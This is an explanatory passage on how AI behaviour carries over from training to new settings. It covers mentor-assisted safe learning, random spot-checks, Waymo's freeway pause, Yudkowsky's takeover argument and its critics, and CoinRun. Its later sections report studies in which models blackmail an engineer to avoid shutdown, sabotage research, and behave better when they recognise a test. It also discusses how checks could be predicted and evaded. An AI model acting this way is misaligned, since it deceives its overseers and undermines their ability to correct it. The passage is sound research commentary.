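The left side is the change in safety from using advice about situation $x'$ in situation $x$, and the right side is proportional to the distance between the two situations. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of spots on an X-ray. A 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot usually carry a similar risk of cancer, so advice about one is useful for the other.

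This assumption is not enough on its own. Plaut, Zhu and Russell prove that in the worst case, if the share of situations in which an agent asks its mentor for help shrinks to zero, the agent is almost certain to cause a catastrophe if it runs long enough. This is true even when the situations are i.i.d. and the mentor would never cause a catastrophe.

The proof divides the situations into many sections, each with its own safe action. Suppose there are 10,000 sections and a million steps, and the agent asks 1,000 questions. It then knows the safe action in at most a tenth of the sections and has to guess in the rest, so it makes about 450,000 wrong guesses. Under the assumption with $L = 1$, a wrong guess can carry an average risk of one in 40,000, which adds up to about 11 expected catastrophes.

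The main positive result also assumes that the mentor's policy belongs to a known set that an online learner could learn if mistakes were harmless. The agent follows an ordinary online learner but asks the mentor at random times to keep learning. It also asks whenever the mentor has not chosen the proposed action in any earlier situation within distance $\varepsilon$ of the current one.

The online learner limits the number of mistakes, and the second exception limits the extra risk from each of them to $L\varepsilon$. If there are 20 mistakes and each adds a risk of at most one in 1,000, the total extra risk is at most 2 percent. Plaut and colleagues prove that with a suitable choice of $\varepsilon$, the total extra risk and the share of questions both go to zero as $T$ grows.

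The 2025 paper extends this to agents that must also do useful work in an environment with irreversible actions. No agent can do this by trial and error alone, because if one untried action leads to lasting success and another to lasting failure, the agent's experience doesn't indicate which is which. Plaut and colleagues prove that, with a mentor and the same kinds of assumption, the agent's average reward per step approaches the mentor's, while the share of steps on which it asks the mentor a question again goes to zero. The agent doesn't need a reset after errors, and the number of possible situations can be infinite.

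The improvement can be extremely slow. If $n$ numbers describe a situation, the limit on the share of questions shrinks in proportion to $T^{-1/(2n+2)}$. Halving it takes a run 16 times as long when $n$ is 1, and about four million times as long when $n$ is 10. Plaut and colleagues suggest that an initial set of examples could help, because the agent would not have to ask about every kind of situation.

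The agent must also measure distances between situations perfectly, which amounts to having a perfect out-of-distribution detector, so it faces the difficulties that Fang and colleagues identified. The guarantee only compares the agent with its mentor, so it is worth little if the mentor is careless or too busy to answer. An agent that gets no answer can decline to act, but doing nothing is not always safe. For example, a surgical robot may not be able to stop safely halfway through an operation.

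### Checking random cases during use

A guarantee about the finished system can hold even if the training data come from a different distribution. The training data affect how accurate the system is, but testers can measure that accuracy with the right test cases, such as ones picked at random from those that arrive during use.

Suppose a chatbot answers 300,000 requests in a month, and experts check 3,000 of its answers, picked at random. If they find no errors, the company can be 95 percent confident that at most about 0.1 percent of the month's answers were wrong. This holds even if the requests changed completely from one week to the next. The random choice makes the checked and unchecked answers exchangeable, so the company needs no assumption about where the requests came from. But the result covers only that month, and applying it to the next one requires assuming that both months'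 requests come from the same distribution.

Checks made after an irreversible action come too late to prevent harm. A company could instead hold a random 1 percent of an agent's actions for approval before they take effect. But if the agent attempted 69 harmful actions, there would be about an even chance that none of them would be held.

The checks also lose their value if the system can predict which cases people will check, because it could behave differently on those. Prediction is much harder if people choose the cases at random after the system has answered, especially if they use a physical source of randomness rather than a program whose output the system might work out. A system could still change its behaviour in response to something that varies with time, such as the date or a news event. Checks made before the change would find nothing wrong, though later ones could reveal it.

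Someone must also know the right answers. On questions too hard for the experts, the system could give an argument for each answer, since judging an argument is often easier than finding the answer. But people can find a wrong argument convincing. The random sample would then give an accurate estimate of how often the system convinces its checkers, which may be more often than it is right.

### Keeping the system out of the new environment

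A company can also restrict a system to the kinds of cases it has handled well. Suppose the kinds the company keeps made up a share $s$ of the test cases. Each remaining case becomes at most $1/s$ times as common as before, so by the density-ratio bound the failure rate is at most $R_P(f)/s$. If the old rate was 1 percent and the company keeps a quarter of the cases, the new rate is at most 4 percent. The company can get a better estimate of the new rate by counting the test failures within that quarter, though this uses a smaller sample.

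Waymo narrowed its cars' environment this way in November 2026, a year after its freeway service began. Kelety (2026), in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*, reports that three driverless Waymo cars drove into a freeway construction zone on November 5. The next day, another tried to pass police vehicles that were slowing traffic. On November 11, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. Sataua (2026), in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, reports that Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide. The company continued to offer rides on city streets.

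Waymo said that the encounters in the construction zone caused no injuries or collisions. The department still called the freeway service an "imminent hazard", because the cars had repeatedly entered zones where people were working. Counting such incidents as failures is sensible when injuries are too rare to measure, because estimating an injury rate would mean waiting for the injuries that the count is meant to help prevent.

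The pause was also Waymo's second that year. According to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides*, Waymo had stopped its freeway service in May, partly because its cars had tried to drive through construction sites, and recalled 3,800 vehicles in June. It resumed freeway driving in July, but whatever it had changed evidently did not solve the problem. Waymo had predicted before the launch that construction and police activity would be different on freeways. Its cars still had trouble with both, so knowing in advance how freeways would differ was not enough to make the cars safe there.

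Narrowing the environment can also change the part that remains. Losing the freeways can change the cars' routes and make trips longer, as Engadget notes. Trips that used to take the freeway may now bring more traffic to streets that were less common in Waymo's records.

A system that stays out of an environment also collects no new evidence about it. California will lift its ban only when Waymo shows that it has corrected the faults. Waymo told Kelety that it was continuing freeway tests with trained specialists behind the wheel. These tests provide samples of freeway driving while a person can still prevent a crash. But whenever a specialist takes over, Waymo has to estimate what the car would have done alone.

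## The alignment argument: from safe tests to settings where failure cannot be undone

When a Waymo car makes a mistake during a freeway test, a specialist can take the wheel. Some researchers who work on *alignment*, the problem of getting AI systems to act as people intend, worry about a system so powerful that nobody could regain control of it. They fear that a system might behave well in every safe test and then badly once it has the power to do permanent harm.

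### The argument step by step

Yudkowsky set out the argument in *AGI Ruin* (2022), whose title refers to artificial general intelligence, or AI with the full range of human mental abilities. He made it again with Nate Soares in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Its core has four premises and a conclusion:

1. If a system is able to kill everyone and has aims that lead it to do so, running it is fatal. Developers can therefore safely train and test an unproven system only where it lacks that ability.
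2. Someone will eventually run a system that has the ability.
3. That system's situation will differ from every test in exactly this respect. It will have a real opportunity to overpower people, and it will be able to tell.
4. If it takes the opportunity, nobody will get a second try.
5. Good behaviour must therefore carry over from the safe setting to the dangerous one the first time.

In the barrel example, a green ball stands for an opportunity to overpower people. The first barrel contains none, so a larger sample from it doesn't help. Bernoulli's advice to draw again from the new barrel doesn't help either, because a single bad draw could be a failure that cannot be undone.

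Bounds based on distance give little assurance of safety, even if such opportunities are rare. Suppose that one case in a million gives a system a real opportunity, and that real use otherwise matches the tests. The total variation distance is then one in a million, so the average failure rate can hardly change. But ten million cases would include about ten opportunities. If the system took each one with a probability of 10 percent, it would have about a 65 percent chance of taking at least one. The safe tests cannot directly measure that 10 percent, because they contain no real opportunities.

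Holden Karnofsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, compares the problem with Shakespeare's *King Lear*. Lear divides his kingdom according to how well his daughters profess their love. Two of them flatter him while he holds power and show their contempt as soon as they hold it themselves. Lear can observe them only before he transfers power, and the transfer changes how they behave. His test also leads him to disinherit the one daughter who refuses to flatter him. Developers could make a similar mistake if they train an AI system by rewarding it for seeming loyal.

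*AGI Ruin* adds that some problems may not appear at all in weaker systems. For example, a system has to be fairly capable before it could deliberately look more aligned than it is. Yudkowsky guesses that about half of a superintelligent system's other problems would appear only after such deception had become possible. He accepts that researchers can produce some problems early, in a laboratory. To benefit fully, they would have to foresee which problems are coming, produce them in the right form, and find remedies that still work on the more capable system.

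None of this shows how much the change of setting matters. One critic replied to Yudkowsky online that a machine built in America usually works in Australia. The two places differ in many ways, but few of those differences affect the machine. Being able to overpower people could plausibly matter, though, because it changes what a system could gain by behaving badly.

### No guarantee and probable failure

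The five steps support the claim that safe tests alone cannot guarantee good behaviour in the dangerous setting. They do not show that bad behaviour there is likely.

Suppose training could produce either of two systems. One behaves well everywhere, and the other behaves well only while it lacks power. Both pass every safe test, so passing leaves the odds between them unchanged. Someone who started at even odds, or at 99 to 1 in favour of the good system, should hold the same odds after a million tests. Anyone who claims that failure is likely must therefore argue that training tends to produce the bad kind of system.

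Yudkowsky does make that stronger claim. He writes that he is not asking for proof or certainty, and that he would accept a powerful, useful system with less than a 50 percent chance of killing more than a billion people. He thinks current methods will not achieve even that. This conclusion needs several further premises:

- **Training does not reliably instil the goal it rewards.** Yudkowsky's evidence is human evolution. Natural selection favoured people who left more descendants, but people do not generally pursue that as a goal, and they invented contraception.
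- **Skills carry over further than good aims.** A system with false beliefs makes wrong predictions, and training corrects them. Nothing similar corrects an aim that fits all the training cases but leads to bad actions elsewhere.
- **The resulting aims favour taking control.** A system with odd aims might have no use for power, or might have stronger reasons not to seize it.
- **People do not solve the problem first, and the system succeeds.** Failures in weaker systems might lead developers to a remedy, or an attempt to take control might fail.

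A Lawfare review similarly argues that the book's central thesis depends on how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would defeat humanity, and what happens before anyone builds a superhuman system. The review concludes that Yudkowsky and Soares do not settle these questions, and perhaps cannot.

### Evolution, ice cream and animal breeding

The alignment researcher Quintin Pope, who in 2023 put the chance of an AI catastrophe at about 5 percent, thinks evolution is the wrong comparison. Natural selection acts on genes, which shape how a brain learns and what it finds rewarding, but selection has little direct influence on what a particular person comes to value. AI training, by contrast, directly adjusts the weights that store a network's learned behaviour.

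Yudkowsky often uses ice cream as an example. Evolution gave humans a taste for sugar, fat and salt, which once led them to eat honey and gazelle meat and now leads them to eat ice cream. Pope replies that people like ice cream because they have eaten it and found it rewarding, not because they learned to like gazelle and carried a faulty preference into the modern world. Ancient and modern people are therefore like two systems trained on different data, rather than one trained system in two environments. Two separately trained systems will usually differ more, so the evolution example makes transfer look less reliable than it is. Pope adds that our ancestors could not have learned to value genetic fitness because they had no concept of it, whereas language models learn about human values during training.

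Yudkowsky had anticipated such objections in *AGI Ruin*. He answered that evolution is the only process we have seen produce general intelligence by optimising for something else, so we should take its result seriously. But a single case is weak support for a high probability, especially since evolution differs from AI training in known ways.

Pope's remedy is to avoid rewarding AI systems for bad actions, which he admits is not easy. This directly affects only actions that occur in training. Developers cannot safely let a system make a real attempt to overpower humanity there, so they would still depend on it applying what it learned from smaller misdeeds to that case.

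Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, considers animal breeding a better comparison for AI training than natural selection, because developers deliberately choose what to train for. If breeders selected people for friendliness and *corrigibility* (willingness to accept correction), he thinks those people would probably show both traits across the current range of human behaviour. He thinks the traits could eventually fail to hold, but perhaps only at abilities far beyond ours.

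A staff member at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Soares leads, gave a personal answer using tigers as an example. A tiger's prey cannot easily tell orange from green, so natural selection produced an animal that is well hidden from deer but bright orange to us. Selection controls only traits the selector can detect. AI developers also know much less about what they are starting with than dog breeders, who know a dog's basic nature and still ended up with pugs that struggle to breathe.

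A critic of that answer pointed out that neural networks have an inductive bias towards simple rules, so one has to argue that training will actually find a bad rule, not just that many strange rules would pass the same tests. Developers can also train a network on billions of examples, far more than any breeder could use. The staff member agreed that the bias is real and a reason for some hope, but thought it too weak to solve the problem. The tiger example shows how selection can miss something important, but we can't use it to estimate how often AI training will.

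### How human-like an AI's motives must be

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that training will give AI systems strange, inhuman motives. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in an essay written shortly before he joined Anthropic, finds this plausible but denies that it makes disaster nearly certain. He argues that strange motives imply strange behaviour in some situations, but that behaviour doesn't have to be catastrophic in the situations a system will face.

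Carlsmith compares such a system with an image classifier. People can alter a picture so that a classifier makes an error no human would, which suggests that it does not recognise cats the way we do, but it may still be reliable enough on ordinary new pictures of cats. Similarly, one AI system might act on the human concept of honesty and another on a slightly different concept, which Carlsmith calls "schmonesty". The two concepts agree in every training case and test but differ in some other cases. The second system is dangerous only if they differ in cases that matter. When two honest people disagree about bizarre hypothetical cases, we do not usually conclude that one of them is untrustworthy.

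How much a small error matters depends on what the system does with the concept. If a system pushes the world as far as it can towards some outcome, a slightly wrong outcome may be disastrous. A system that follows instructions and refuses to seize power only has to sort its possible actions into acceptable and unacceptable ones. Carlsmith compares the first system's task to producing the most cat-like image possible, and the second's to recognising a new picture of a cat. He thinks the second task tolerates more error, and that developers should aim for systems that do this kind of task.

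Image classifiers support Carlsmith's comparison only in part. Many did nearly as well on new pictures of similar difficulty. But some of the models that Miller and colleagues tested on tissue images did very well on images from familiar hospitals and little better than chance on images from a new one. A capable system with hidden aims might also do well on a test in order to mislead its testers, which an image classifier does not do. Carlsmith says he is very worried about this, and that systems that could destroy the world need to be far more reliable than image classifiers. He thinks we should try extremely hard not to depend on powerful systems with strange motives.

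Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that a superintelligent system would constantly meet situations unlike those in its training, because it would be smarter and have more options. Carlsmith answers that developers might be able to separate these two changes. They could make a system more intelligent while it has no dangerous options, train and test it at its new level, and only then give it more freedom. Its abilities would not change in that last step, so the change of setting would be smaller. But the system would still have opportunities it had never had before.

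### Whether smaller failures would come first

AI systems may also approach the dangerous setting gradually. Each generation is somewhat more capable than the last, and people trust it with somewhat more. Researchers who expect this to continue argue that a tendency to pursue hidden aims would cause small failures long before it caused a catastrophe. They think systems that still make mistakes at everything else are unlikely to hide their aims perfectly for years. On this view, developers move through a long series of settings, each similar to the one before, and can test systems in each setting before moving on to the next.

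Yudkowsky replies that even if developers move gradually, they must still apply what they learn from failures people survive to settings where people would not survive a failure. At some point, a system will be the first to have a real chance of winning against people. Developers might not learn enough from early failures, because if they correct every failure they can see, only those they cannot see will remain. A system that would act only when it was sure to win might also give no warning.

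Gradual progress weakens the case that failure is likely, because it gives developers more chances to discover how systems' aims change as they improve. How much it helps depends on whether the last step resembles the earlier ones, which developers cannot determine from the earlier steps alone.

### The agent that ran past the coin

The best-known experiment on whether skills can carry over without the intended goal used a simple video game called CoinRun. In each level, a character starts on the left and must run and jump past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. Lauro Langosco and colleagues reported in 2022 that they had trained a neural network on 100,000 computer-generated levels, with a reward for reaching the coin. The coin was at the far right end of every level.

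They then placed the coin at random. The network still avoided obstacles and enemies skilfully, but it ran to the right end of the level, often passing the coin. Researchers call this *goal misgeneralization*, because the system's skills carry over to the new setting but the goal its developers intended does not. "Get the coin" and "go right" had earned the same reward in every training level, just as the rules for tanks and clouds had given the same answers for all the Army's photographs.

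When the researchers placed the coin at random in 2 percent of the training levels, the failure became much less common. A few cases that separate two goals can therefore help more than many that do not. Such cases are easy to add to a video game, but to separate "behave well" from "behave well while people are in charge", developers would need cases in which people are not in charge.

CoinRun is direct evidence that skills can carry over further than aims, as Yudkowsky claims. But the network was small, and the researchers had chosen a game in which the two goals coincided. The result shows that this kind of failure can happen, but it doesn't measure how common it is in large language models, which learn from far more varied data.

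### Training that carried over and training that did not

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied how far alignment training generalizes in Anthropic's language models. Their main tests put a model in a fictional dilemma where it could pursue its assigned goal by unethical means. In one, the model learns that an engineer who plans to shut it down is having an affair, and it could use the affair to blackmail the engineer. In others, the model could sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22 percent of runs on average.

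They first trained this model on dilemmas similar to those in the tests, using examples in which an AI system always refused to do the unethical thing. This reduced the misbehaviour rate only to 15 percent. The rate fell much further when the system in the examples also gave good ethical reasons for refusing.

Training on a different kind of example was far more efficient. In these examples, a user faces the dilemma and asks for advice, and the model answers thoughtfully and in line with Claude's constitution, Anthropic's description of how Claude should act and why. The model does not have to decide what to do itself, and it uses no tools. The amounts of training data below are in tokens.

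| Training examples | Amount of data | Misbehaviour in the tests |
|---|---|---|
| None added | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, with refusals | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, with refusals and good reasons | 30 million | about 3% |
| More of the same | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users | 3 million | about 1% |

The quality of the advice mattered a lot. Before training, Claude had rewritten each answer to fit the constitution better. Without that step, the misbehaviour rate was 19 percent.

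Kutasov and colleagues also ran automated audits, which look for a wider range of misbehaviour. Training on similar dilemmas did not reduce misbehaviour in these audits, but the model trained to give advice did better than the others. Released models showed the same contrast. Anthropic had trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on dilemmas like those in the tests, and its blackmail rate was close to zero, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5.

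Training on near-copies of a test can therefore raise the score without fixing the underlying problem, so the test no longer reveals it. The score is more informative when the training looks nothing like the test, because a good result then requires the behaviour to carry over from one to the other.

Anthropic's researchers also trained models on documents about the constitution and stories about AI characters who behave well. This training reduced one model's blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent, although the stories were not written to target blackmail. In a separate experiment, the benefits of training on such documents lasted through later reinforcement learning.

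These results are evidence that alignment training can sometimes carry over to very different situations, in this case from advising a user to acting alone with access to a company's email. But every situation in the study was safe for the testers, so the results show transfer only from one safe setting to another. Kutasov and colleagues write that they cannot rule out situations in which Claude would take catastrophic action, and that their methods may work less well on more capable models.

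The Decoder's *AI models follow their values better when they first learn why* reports a related study led by Chloe Li of the Anthropic Fellows Program. Her team trained one copy of a model on documents that explained a set of cheese preferences by pro-American values, and another copy on documents that explained them by affordability. The team then trained both copies on identical statements of those preferences, such as preferring cream cheese over Brie de Meaux. Afterwards, the first copy leaned towards pro-American policy positions, while the second preferred accessible products in art and fashion.

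The statements about cheese fitted both explanations, and the documents each copy was trained on earlier determined which explanation it extended to new topics. Developers can evidently influence a model's inductive bias as well as choose its training examples. The study used the same approach with documents about how an AI system should behave. In scenarios where an agent learns that it will be shut down, the misbehaviour rate of the model Qwen3-32B fell from 54 to 7 percent. The study covered only this form of misbehaviour and did not test whether the effect would persist after reinforcement learning.

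Jack Lindsey was less favourable in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), written for Anthropic's interpretability team. He wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Kutasov and colleagues had found one example of this when training on dilemmas like those in the tests did not improve results on the separate audits. The evidence suggests that alignment training can carry over to settings far from those used in training, but that developers cannot assume it has without checking.

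### When a model recognises a test

Checking becomes harder if a model can tell that it is being tested. If it behaves well only when it recognises a test, its scores on those tests will reveal little about how it behaves the rest of the time.

Suppose a safe model never misbehaves, while an unsafe one misbehaves in 10 percent of the tests it mistakes for real use and in none of the tests it recognises as tests. Testers run 100 independent tests and see no misbehaviour. The last column shows how much this result should raise their odds that the model is safe.

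| Share of tests the unsafe model recognises | Chance that it passes all 100 | Increase in the odds of safety |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | about 1 in 38,000 | 38,000 times |
| 90% | 37% | 2.7 times |
| 99% | 90% | 1.1 times |
| 100% | 100% | none |

If a model recognises 90 percent of tests as tests, a perfect result is only weak evidence that it is safe. Testers could compensate by running about ten times as many tests, but no number is enough if the model recognises every one. The problem is also worse when all the tests share a feature that gives them away, because the model will then tend to recognise all of them or none.

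A safe model might recognise tests as often as an unsafe one, so recognition matters only if it changes what the model does. The talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* cites Anthropic's work on this question, in which researchers suppressed patterns inside Claude Sonnet 4.5 that were associated with being tested. The model then misbehaved somewhat more often, so its good results had depended partly on recognising the tests. According to OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (November 2026), that model showed more signs of knowing that it was being evaluated.

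### Tests built from real use

Testers can make tests harder for a model to recognise by building them from real requests. They take past conversations, remove personal details, delete the old model's last answer and have the new model write its own. Researchers at OpenAI described tests of this kind in December 2025. Real requests lack the contrived details that can give away an invented dilemma. The results also apply more directly to ordinary use, because the tests contain each kind of request about as often as users make it.

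Such tests narrow but don't close the gap between testing and ordinary use. Users may ask a new model for things they never asked of the old one. When a model acts through tools, testers also have to simulate how websites, files and other people would have responded to its new actions, and a mistake in the simulation can let the model detect that it is being tested.

Past conversations also contain no case in which a model could have overpowered humanity. Testers can invent one, but the test is informative only if the model believes the opportunity is real, and a more capable model may be harder to fool. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that researchers might one day understand AI systems well enough to reproduce the internal state that a real opportunity would cause. Any conclusion the researchers drew from that simulated state about the real one would then depend on their theory of how the system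 works, which nobody could safely test in the setting where it matters most.
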